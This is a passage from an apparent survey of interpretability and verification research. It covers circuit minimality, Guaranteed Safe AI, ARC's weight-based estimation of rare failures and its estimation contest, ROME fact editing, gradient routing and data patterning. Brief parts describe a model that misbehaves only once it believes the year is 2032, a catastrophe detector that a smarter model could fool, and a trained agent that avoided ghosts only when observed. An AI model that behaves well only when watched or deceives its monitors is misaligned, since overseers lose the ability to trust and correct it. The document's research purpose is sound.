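*Average sizes, in neurons for MNIST and in filters for the others.*

The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the sampled ones often left out a few parts that mattered. However, finding a sampled circuit takes less than a second, and the networks are all small image models.

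Researchers generally want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network that has six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The network outputs TRUE when an odd number of its parts are TRUE, so its output equals x₂. Several circuits reproduce this output exactly.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Why it falls short of the next grade |
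|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | v₁, v₆ | v₆ is unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | |

The usual search removes one part at a time and keeps each removal that doesn't break the circuit. In the toy network, it removes v₆ and then stops at v₁ to v₅ because removing any one of them changes the output, even though v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. They also prove that combining their two guarantees can ensure this property under certain conditions.

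The toy network also shows that proving a circuit faithful doesn't establish that it is the right explanation. One circuit, v₁, copies x₂, while another, made of v₂ and v₄, recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁. Both match the network on every input. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained networks.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding check, which measures error rates on samples and doesn't prove anything. It breaks the network and its explanation into matching steps and sets four requirements, or axioms. Two say that the explanation's result at each step should match the network's, both when the explanation runs from the beginning and when it starts from the network's own previous result. The other two say that the final answer should stay the same when the explanation's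 result, computed in either of these ways, replaces the network's at that step.

Running from the beginning matters because errors build up. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true, such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)". They found that its first layer reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in its second layer test possible combinations of true and false. They wrote two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one disagreed with the neurons on about 31% of formulas, and the more complicated one on about 18%. Yet when they put each description into the network, the simpler one changed the final answer in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the other. Comparing only the final answers would therefore favor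 the description that matches the neurons less well.

The Clock explanation of modular addition also passed, but only under a lenient definition of agreement that treats two intermediate results as equal if they lead to the same outputs. When Palumbo and colleagues compared the numbers in the second step to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. The explanation gives the right answers but does not closely match the network's intermediate values.

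### Guaranteed Safe AI and the specification problem

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for extending proofs from single networks to AI systems acting in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of an accident.

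Small versions already exist. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller with equations for how the machine moves and a rule about which states are safe. The verifier has to prove that a machine starting in a certified state will stay safe, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the networks have at most about 4,000 weights and six inputs.

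A related benchmark on the stability of a drone replaces the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate, and no verifier can check that accuracy from the network alone.

The specification is harder to write for systems that deal with the public, because the requirement is about meaning and the proof covers only a numerical substitute for it. The safeNLP benchmark, for example, includes a classifier meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each question, safeNLP generates rewordings, converts them and the original into lists of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains those lists. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a person may ask in words that fall outside every box, and a point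 inside a box may not correspond to any sentence.

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that this gap can't be closed in the open world, because nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. Whether a general assistant's output causes harm often depends on what happens afterward. The same chemistry instructions may help one reader pass an exam and another make a poison. A list of forbidden texts can't distinguish these cases, so the specification would have to cover people's intentions and actions, and the world model would have to predict them.

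One reply is that safety doesn't require a complete theory of harm. Engineers can limit a system to a narrow job, such as balancing a power grid, where they already know which voltages and flows are dangerous. They can also make the specification stricter than necessary, though this forbids some harmless actions. When they are uncertain about the world, they can include a range of possibilities in the model, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it.

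Another reply is that AI can do much of the labor that formal methods require. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP, is some evidence for this. It solved 3,108 problems, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But that work had a clear target, because the contest supplied the specifications and a counterexample could expose a wrong answer. If an AI system writes a specification of harm, people still have to judge whether it matches what they meant.

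The case for the proposal is therefore strongest for machines with a limited job and well-understood physics, and much weaker for a general assistant. Narrowing the assistant's job enough to specify it would remove most of its uses. A very strict specification has a similar drawback, since a model that never answers would satisfy it.

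## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case of every unexplained error, so Gross and colleagues suggested settling for estimates of the typical error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has built its research programme on such estimates. Its researchers try to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, and judge an explanation by how accurate it makes that calculation.

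The baseline for comparison is random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. Sampling requires no understanding of how the network works, and it works well for common events. If a network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 runs will usually measure its accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. An explanation passes ARC's test if it gives an estimate at least as accurate as sampling does for the same amount of computation.

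Sampling is much worse at rare events. If a failure happens on one input in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly miss it, yet the failure could become common if the inputs change. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. Someone who could read this condition in the model's weights wouldn't need such documents.

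Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only millions of runs. This shortcut depends on knowing from the network's mechanism that the failure needs all three conditions and that they are independent.

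### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs, and a first look at the weights gives no reason to expect TRUE more often than FALSE. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets TRUE every time. Sampling gives an estimate that 100% of the outputs are TRUE. A mechanistic estimate counts the 100 known cases and assumes that half of the other 900 are TRUE, which gives 55%. If the network does always output TRUE, something in the weights should explain why, and the mechanistic estimate can't reach 100% without that explanation.

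This looks like a handicap, but Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, conjecture that mechanistic estimates never have to lose to sampling. Their matching sampling principle is roughly that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation to feed into it, such that for any computing budget the estimator:

- takes no longer than sampling would,
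- has an average squared error no larger than sampling's, and
- is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second, random input, and the estimator has to do well on average over that input's possible values. An explanation too short to list all the answers has to describe the network's structure instead.

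Neyman and colleagues argue for the principle with the example of a logic circuit that outputs TRUE 49% of the time, although a rough calculation gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, it must come from some structure in the circuit. Several gates may share inputs, for example, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten inputs, without explaining why the figure is 49%, because the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations with about a tenth of the work of sampling.

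An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so Neyman and colleagues also propose a version in which a second procedure runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network learns. They think this procedure might take about as much computation as the training itself.

These explanations don't have to be readable by people, which sets ARC apart from nearly all the work on circuits and neuron labels. Neyman and colleagues expect them to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and possibly to be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. Such an explanation could help engineers verify a network, but it wouldn't help a person choose a mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how engineers might still use one to shape a network. They would use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train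 the network to lower that estimate, even if no sample had ever shown the failure.

### Ten parameters

*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

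The smallest network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller of the two. Its error rate is about 1 in 13,000, and ARC's researchers worked out why from its ten weights.

They first rescaled the neurons, which changes the weights but not the outputs. If x₀ is positive, the neurons then hold these values after the second number:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − αx₀)

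h₂ = ReLU(γx₀ − x₁)

The weight α is at most 1, and γ is at least 1. The first neuron counts in favour of answering "x₀ is smaller", and the second in favour of "x₁ is smaller". There are three cases:

- If x₁ is less than αx₀, only h₂ is on. The network answers that x₁ is smaller, which is right.
- If x₁ is more than γx₀, only h₁ is on. The network answers that x₀ is smaller, which is also right.
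- If x₁ lies between them, both neurons are on. The network then compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are combinations of its weights.

The network can only go wrong in the third case. Training made a₀ and a₁ equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048. Suppose a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 1.00049. Given the numbers 1 and 1.0003, the network compares 1.00049 with 1.0003 and wrongly identifies the second number as smaller.

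On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the network's dividing line is therefore about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the true one. The case where x₀ is negative works in the same way, so there are two thin wedges of errors, with a total angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that makes every direction on the graph equally likely. A full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is

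(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/12,900

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. Computing it takes only a few arithmetic steps, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry 10 bits. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of every fact about the weights that it relies on, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains once the explanation is known. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

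For the ten-parameter network, the researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which adds 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in the four regions where only one neuron is on adds 4 bits. In each of the two regions where both are on, a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. The total is 40 bits, which leaves almost no surprise over. The researchers think training plausibly used about that much optimisation, but they didn't measure it.

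The explanation also shows how to improve the network. If α and γ are both 1, the third case disappears, and the neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). With output weights of 1 and −1, the score for "x₀ is smaller" is x₁ − x₀ and the score for "x₁ is smaller" is x₀ − x₁. For x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 5, the scores are 2 and −2. This hand-set network is right for every pair of different numbers.

### From 32 parameters to 432

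Checking every region works for a list of two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the list's length. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries among its weights to avoid checking each region separately, and estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would. They consider the network more or less fully understood, though they are less sure of this than for the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

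A third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers could explain some of it. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far (or 0, if every number so far is negative):

new A = old A + old B

new B = ReLU(x − old A − old B)

Neuron A holds the previous maximum, and neuron B holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. As the network reads 3, 5 and 2, for example, (A, B) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sum is always the maximum so far. Three more neurons use A and B to compute maximums, and two of these maximums leave out one recent number. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

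The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But they didn't show that the trained network works this way. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in the handmade version. They also had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations. The explanation is accurate in what it covers and led to a better design, but it is incomplete by ARC's standard because it doesn't yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

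The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, so the challenge tests each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. No solution seems to have been published as of early December 2026. A language model can easily do the task this network performs, so ARC considers understanding networks like this one practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

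### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of ordinary neurons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method summarises the distribution of inputs with a few statistics and calculates how each layer changes these statistics.

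The pair of units from the section on proofs shows how this works:

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 2. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is σ/√(2π), so we can calculate without running the network that u and v each average 0.564.

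Now add a neuron that computes ReLU(u − v). If we use only the means and variances of u and v, we treat them as independent and estimate the neuron's average as 0.466, which is too low because u and v are never on together. If we also include their covariance, which measures how they vary together, the estimate becomes 0.564, which is exactly right.

Accounting for covariance doesn't always make the estimate exact. For ReLU(u + v), the same method gives an average of 1.165, but the true average is 1.128. The method treats u + v as if it followed a bell curve, whereas u + v is never negative and its distribution has a long tail on one side. The next correction measures this lopsidedness.

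These statistics are called cumulants. Means are first-order cumulants, variances and covariances are second-order, and measures of lopsidedness are third-order. The method tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order, K, through the network. It computes the effect of the weights on the cumulants exactly, but approximates the effect of each ReLU. In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/nᴷ when n is large.

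To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² operations. The two costs compare as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²

best cumulant method: n/ε²

The cumulant method is therefore faster by a factor of the width, n. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth when the target mean squared error is on the order of 1/n² or smaller. The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and it leaves out constant factors, which can be large in deep networks.

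Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, in which the methods' advantage over sampling shrank with depth. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The methods often take longer to run than sampling, because no serious attempt was made to optimise them for real hardware.

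The results for rare outputs are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often it did. Their cumulant method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer (about 1 in 570,000), and it beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

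None of this carries over directly to trained networks. The method starts by treating activations as Gaussian and adds the largest corrections one would expect in a random network. Training can make particular higher-order corrections important, and the method gives no way to choose which of the enormous number to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

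ARC's other published successes have the same limit. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the answers to several mathematical problems, such as what share of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula, but none of these problems has learned parameters. In late 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer, but not a finished method.

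The evidence from trained language models so far favours methods that don't depend on understanding them. Hilton describes an experiment that estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would make a particular word, such as "tree", their top choice for the next token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which deliberately picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice. However, the activation-based method used only the last hidden layer, so this was a weak test of what a full explanation could do.

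### A contest between estimators

In June 2026, ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) asked entrants to predict a random network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, allowed any method, including sampling. It scored each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, with a fixed minimum for that share. Lower scores were better.

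| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Ordinary runs the budget would pay for | about 32,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Sampling did best in Phase 1. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey by one of the entrants, reports that the leading published entries didn't use randomly chosen inputs. Several used a fixed set of about 66,000 inputs, arranged in opposite pairs and spread very evenly over all directions. One entrant calculated that the expected error was about a third lower than with the same number of random opposite pairs.

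The best purely mechanistic entry had nearly eight times the error of the estimate from these evenly spread inputs on the same networks. Its error was still 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method. Depth was the main difficulty. The survey's figures imply that doubling the number of layers multiplied the error of the third-order method by about 6 and that of the fourth-order method by about 17.

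Another entry, from the same team as that mechanistic one, combined the two approaches. It used evenly spread inputs, then corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers. The correction reduced the error by about 18%, and the entry had one of the best published scores. The scores come from the public leaderboard, from which the organisers removed two top entries that no published method could explain.

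AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* confirms that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would therefore show only that they work on networks of that shape.

*Everything we tried*, written by 504aldo in September, describes an entry that ranked about tenth and used no sampling. It was a third-order cumulant method with an approximation of the fourth order that needed little computation. Claude wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. The original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget, but this version used about a quarter of the budget. Its score was roughly 200 times better than 504aldo's figure for pure sampling. Entries near the top had less error and used less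 computation, but 504aldo didn't know how they worked.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October. One entrant wrote on the contest's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking seems to be public as of early December, so it is unclear how much the winning entries relied on sampling. The September leaderboard may not be a reliable guide, because the final ranking depends on new networks that entrants haven't seen.

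### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the work on random networks, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. He described its programme as resting on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity.

Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to be right. When simulated billiard balls end up more often on one side of the table, or a search algorithm works far better than expected, people have nearly always found a reason eventually. Mathematicians and physicists routinely assume there is one. He argues that neural networks differ from these systems only in being more complex.

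Christiano gives the second bet less than a 50% chance of success. Mathematicians could find and explain their regularities by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated ones, so ARC hopes a similar automatic search can find the explanations. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

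One objection to the first bet is that the historical record is selective, since people remember the solved puzzles. Some regularities may also have no short explanation, a possibility Gross and colleagues raised about the errors that cancel in their transformers. The matching sampling principle partly avoids the problem because it lets an estimator treat unexplained details as random and check some cases directly. The estimator needs to explain only enough to do as well as sampling.

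The second bet has less evidence behind it. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into explaining the trained 432-parameter network and failed. But they worked mostly by hand, and the bet is about automatic methods that don't yet exist for trained networks.

It is also unclear what would refute the principle, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. If an estimator fails, ARC can reply that nobody has found the right explanation yet, and if one succeeds, someone still has to judge whether it was mechanistic. ARC's researchers had hoped to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. Having that margin is a purely mathematical property, so AI systems could then have searched for estimators with it.

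The stronger conjecture is almost certainly false. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related statement, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. They had also noticed that some refined kinds of sampling often beat random sampling by the same margin, so the margin wouldn't have distinguished mechanistic methods from sampling anyway. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only a small setback for ARC's programme, but it leaves them without a simple formal test for the mechanistic methods they are looking for.

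Even if both bets turn out right, an estimate will only be as good as the definition of failure it uses. Neyman and colleagues imagine a "catastrophe detector", built from other AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. They acknowledge that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The estimated probability of an alarm would then be low and correct, but the probability of an actual catastrophe could be much higher.

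## Changing a network by acting on its mechanisms

An estimate from the weights tests an explanation of a network as it is. Engineers who want to design networks also need to predict what will happen when they change one. If an explanation of a mechanism is right, changing the mechanism should change the behaviour as predicted and leave almost everything else unchanged.

The hand-written quotation network, which starts to fail at the 55th word, passes this test. Raising its attention head's score for a quotation mark from 4 to 8 should increase the limit from 54 words to 2,980 without causing errors on text the network already gets right, and anyone can check this by making the edit.

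Interventions work less reliably in trained networks. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes a test on a mixture-of-experts model in which researchers had identified experts linked to concepts such as religion and clock times. They removed one of these experts where the model had naturally selected it, and found no reliable difference in damage compared with removing a matched expert that had no such link. The model may have compensated for the missing expert, and its score on clock times started at 99.98%, which left little room to see a drop.

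### Rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it. They located facts by a method called causal tracing, which takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" less likely.
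3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers mattered more than attention there, so Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers work like a lookup table, in which the name supplies a key and the layer returns a value that encodes information about the subject.

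Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites one entry in this table. If W is the matrix that turns keys into values, k is the key for "Space Needle" and v is a value that makes the model answer "Paris", the new matrix is

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and is included to limit the damage to other entries. Without C, and with all keys of length 1, a key at right angles to k would be unaffected, while one with a cosine similarity of 0.6 would get 60% of the change, so similar subjects are most at risk.

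Meng and colleagues used 7,500 false facts to compare ROME with fine-tuning (further training on new text) on GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Model prefers the new answer | It also does so in other wordings | It still prefers the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
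| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME clearly did better than fine-tuning, but its edits had side effects. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Human judges also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change what it gives as Seattle's iconic landmark, so ROME changes a word association more than anything like a belief.

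### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly.

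Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two numbers make the result look slightly stronger than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

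Meng and colleagues compared averages, and on average both tracing effects and successful edits peak in the middle layers. But an engineer can't use these averages to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, which is plausible because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If two layers add 1 and 2 in favour of "Seattle", an edit in any other layer that adds 5 in favour of "Paris" will outweigh them.

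A successful edit therefore shows that a behaviour can be controlled from a certain place, but it is weak evidence that the original mechanism is there. Later work has found cases where knowing the location does help. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a small set of attention heads removes certain capabilities. However, removing an ability is a different task from rewriting a fact, and the experiment with experts shows that removal can fail too.

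### Choosing where learning happens

If mechanisms are hard to find after training, engineers could decide beforehand where to put them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the whole network process every text but controls which weights learn from it. It multiplies the gradients flowing back through chosen parts of the network by a mask, whose values are usually 1 to allow learning or 0 to block it.

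Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and the right output for any text about viruses is 6. The mask blocks updates to w₁ on texts labelled as virology, so w₂ rises to 6. On a later unlabelled virology text, the output is already right, so the gradient is 0 and w₁ stays at 0. Deleting w₂ then removes the knowledge, including what w₁ would otherwise have learned from the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In a real training run, labelled and unlabelled texts are mixed from the start, so w₁ would also learn some of the knowledge.

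The researchers tested the method on a small transformer trained on children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They wanted the model to be bad at forest stories and good at the rest. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the ability more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. When every forest story had a label, leaving them out resisted this retraining best. A conventional method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its knowledge had the strongest effect at first, but retraining on the 64 stories undid most of it.

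The method also worsened performance on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. A larger experiment had the same problem. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion wasn't selective. After brief training on web text to repair the damage and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology but only 0.032 above it on web text. The difference is real but small, and the test measured loss rather than whether the model could still help someone do harm.

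The results also depend on which tokens are routed and where. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a later variant that removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. This variant gave a better trade-off than data filtering or earlier kinds of gradient routing, and it resisted attempts to retrain the knowledge, but it made training less efficient.

Routing also helps when labels are scarce. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid, where the trainer could observe only some of the outcomes and the agent could tell which ones. Ordinary reward training produced an agent that avoided ghosts only when observed and otherwise went to nearby ones. With routing, each goal had its own part of the network, and the researchers used only the part trained to reach diamonds. Routing did about as well with 5% of squares observed as the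 other methods did with six times as many.

### Choosing the data that builds a mechanism

Gradient routing changes the training algorithm. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, leave the algorithm alone and change how much weight it gives to each piece of data. They first measure how a slight change in the data would affect structures inside the network. If dh is the change in data and dμ the resulting change in structure, then for small changes

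dμ = χ dh

where χ is a table of measured sensitivities. To get a desired change in structure, they solve this equation backwards for dh.

For example, suppose adding one unit of data X strengthens structure A by 2 and structure B by 1, while adding one unit of data Y strengthens only B, by 1. The trainer can then strengthen A by 2 without changing B by adding one unit of X and removing one unit of Y.

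Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit, a pair of attention steps that continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it last time. In a two-layer model with 3 million weights, they used the sensitivities to identify the tokens that drive the circuit's formation. Ignoring those tokens in training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Counting them two or four times made it form sooner, and counting them four times often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a fairly easy test, because a model that never learns from repeated phrases would probably not learn to repeat them.

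In a second, harder experiment, the task was to accept correctly nested brackets, such as (()), and reject all other sequences. Wang and Murfet left the training data without sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets, and only the missing sequences would show which rule it had learned.

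With the original data, 100 models averaged 31% on those missing sequences, so most of them counted. Wang and Murfet then looked for training examples that would make one rule harder to implement, meaning that the network's weights would have to be set more precisely. They found that adding sequences that were nested except for two extra closing brackets should make the nesting rule harder in this way. All 100 models trained on that mixture learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Both rules reject the added sequences, so the new examples weren't evidence for one rule over the other.

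The attempt to favour nesting also worked, raising the average to 49.7%, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They had chosen examples to make counting harder, but when they measured the networks, they found that the examples had made both rules easier, and nesting more so. They suggest that the change in data was too large for an equation about small changes. An engineer who looked only at the models' accuracy would have thought it confirmed the mistaken explanation.

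### Arithmetic and pirate speech

Goodfire wants to make such choices for each training text, which it calls intentional design. Its example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate.

Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to separate these lessons. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's activation by the inner product of the feature's direction and the gradient, then averages the result over the text. This estimates how strongly the text would push the model along that feature. In the example, the lessons include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A person could then write "stop talking like a pirate", and a language model could decide from that which lessons to keep.

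The obvious way to carry out that decision is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient, and Goodfire reports that this fails. A small calculation shows why. Let a model's tendency to use pirate words be a + b, where a is a pirate feature in a middle layer and b is whatever later layers add. Both start at 0, and the text calls for a total of 1, so the loss is

(1 − a − b)²

Ordinary training raises a and b to 0.5 each. If someone deletes a's gradient, a stays at 0 and b rises to 1. The total is still 1, and the model still talks like a pirate, but through b alone.

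*Preventative steering* changes what there is to learn. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait, and the trainer adds it to the activations during training. In the example, this means supplying the 1 from outside, which makes the loss

(1 − a − b − 1)²

This is already 0 when a and b are 0, so training changes neither. When the trainer stops adding the vector, the tendency returns to 0.

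*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes a concept from the activations while the model trains, so that later layers can't use it. This helps when the model could fit the data in two ways and one of them needs the unwanted concept. It wouldn't help in the pirate example as set out here, because the model must predict pirate words to fit the text, whatever the middle layer contains, and b would still rise to 1.

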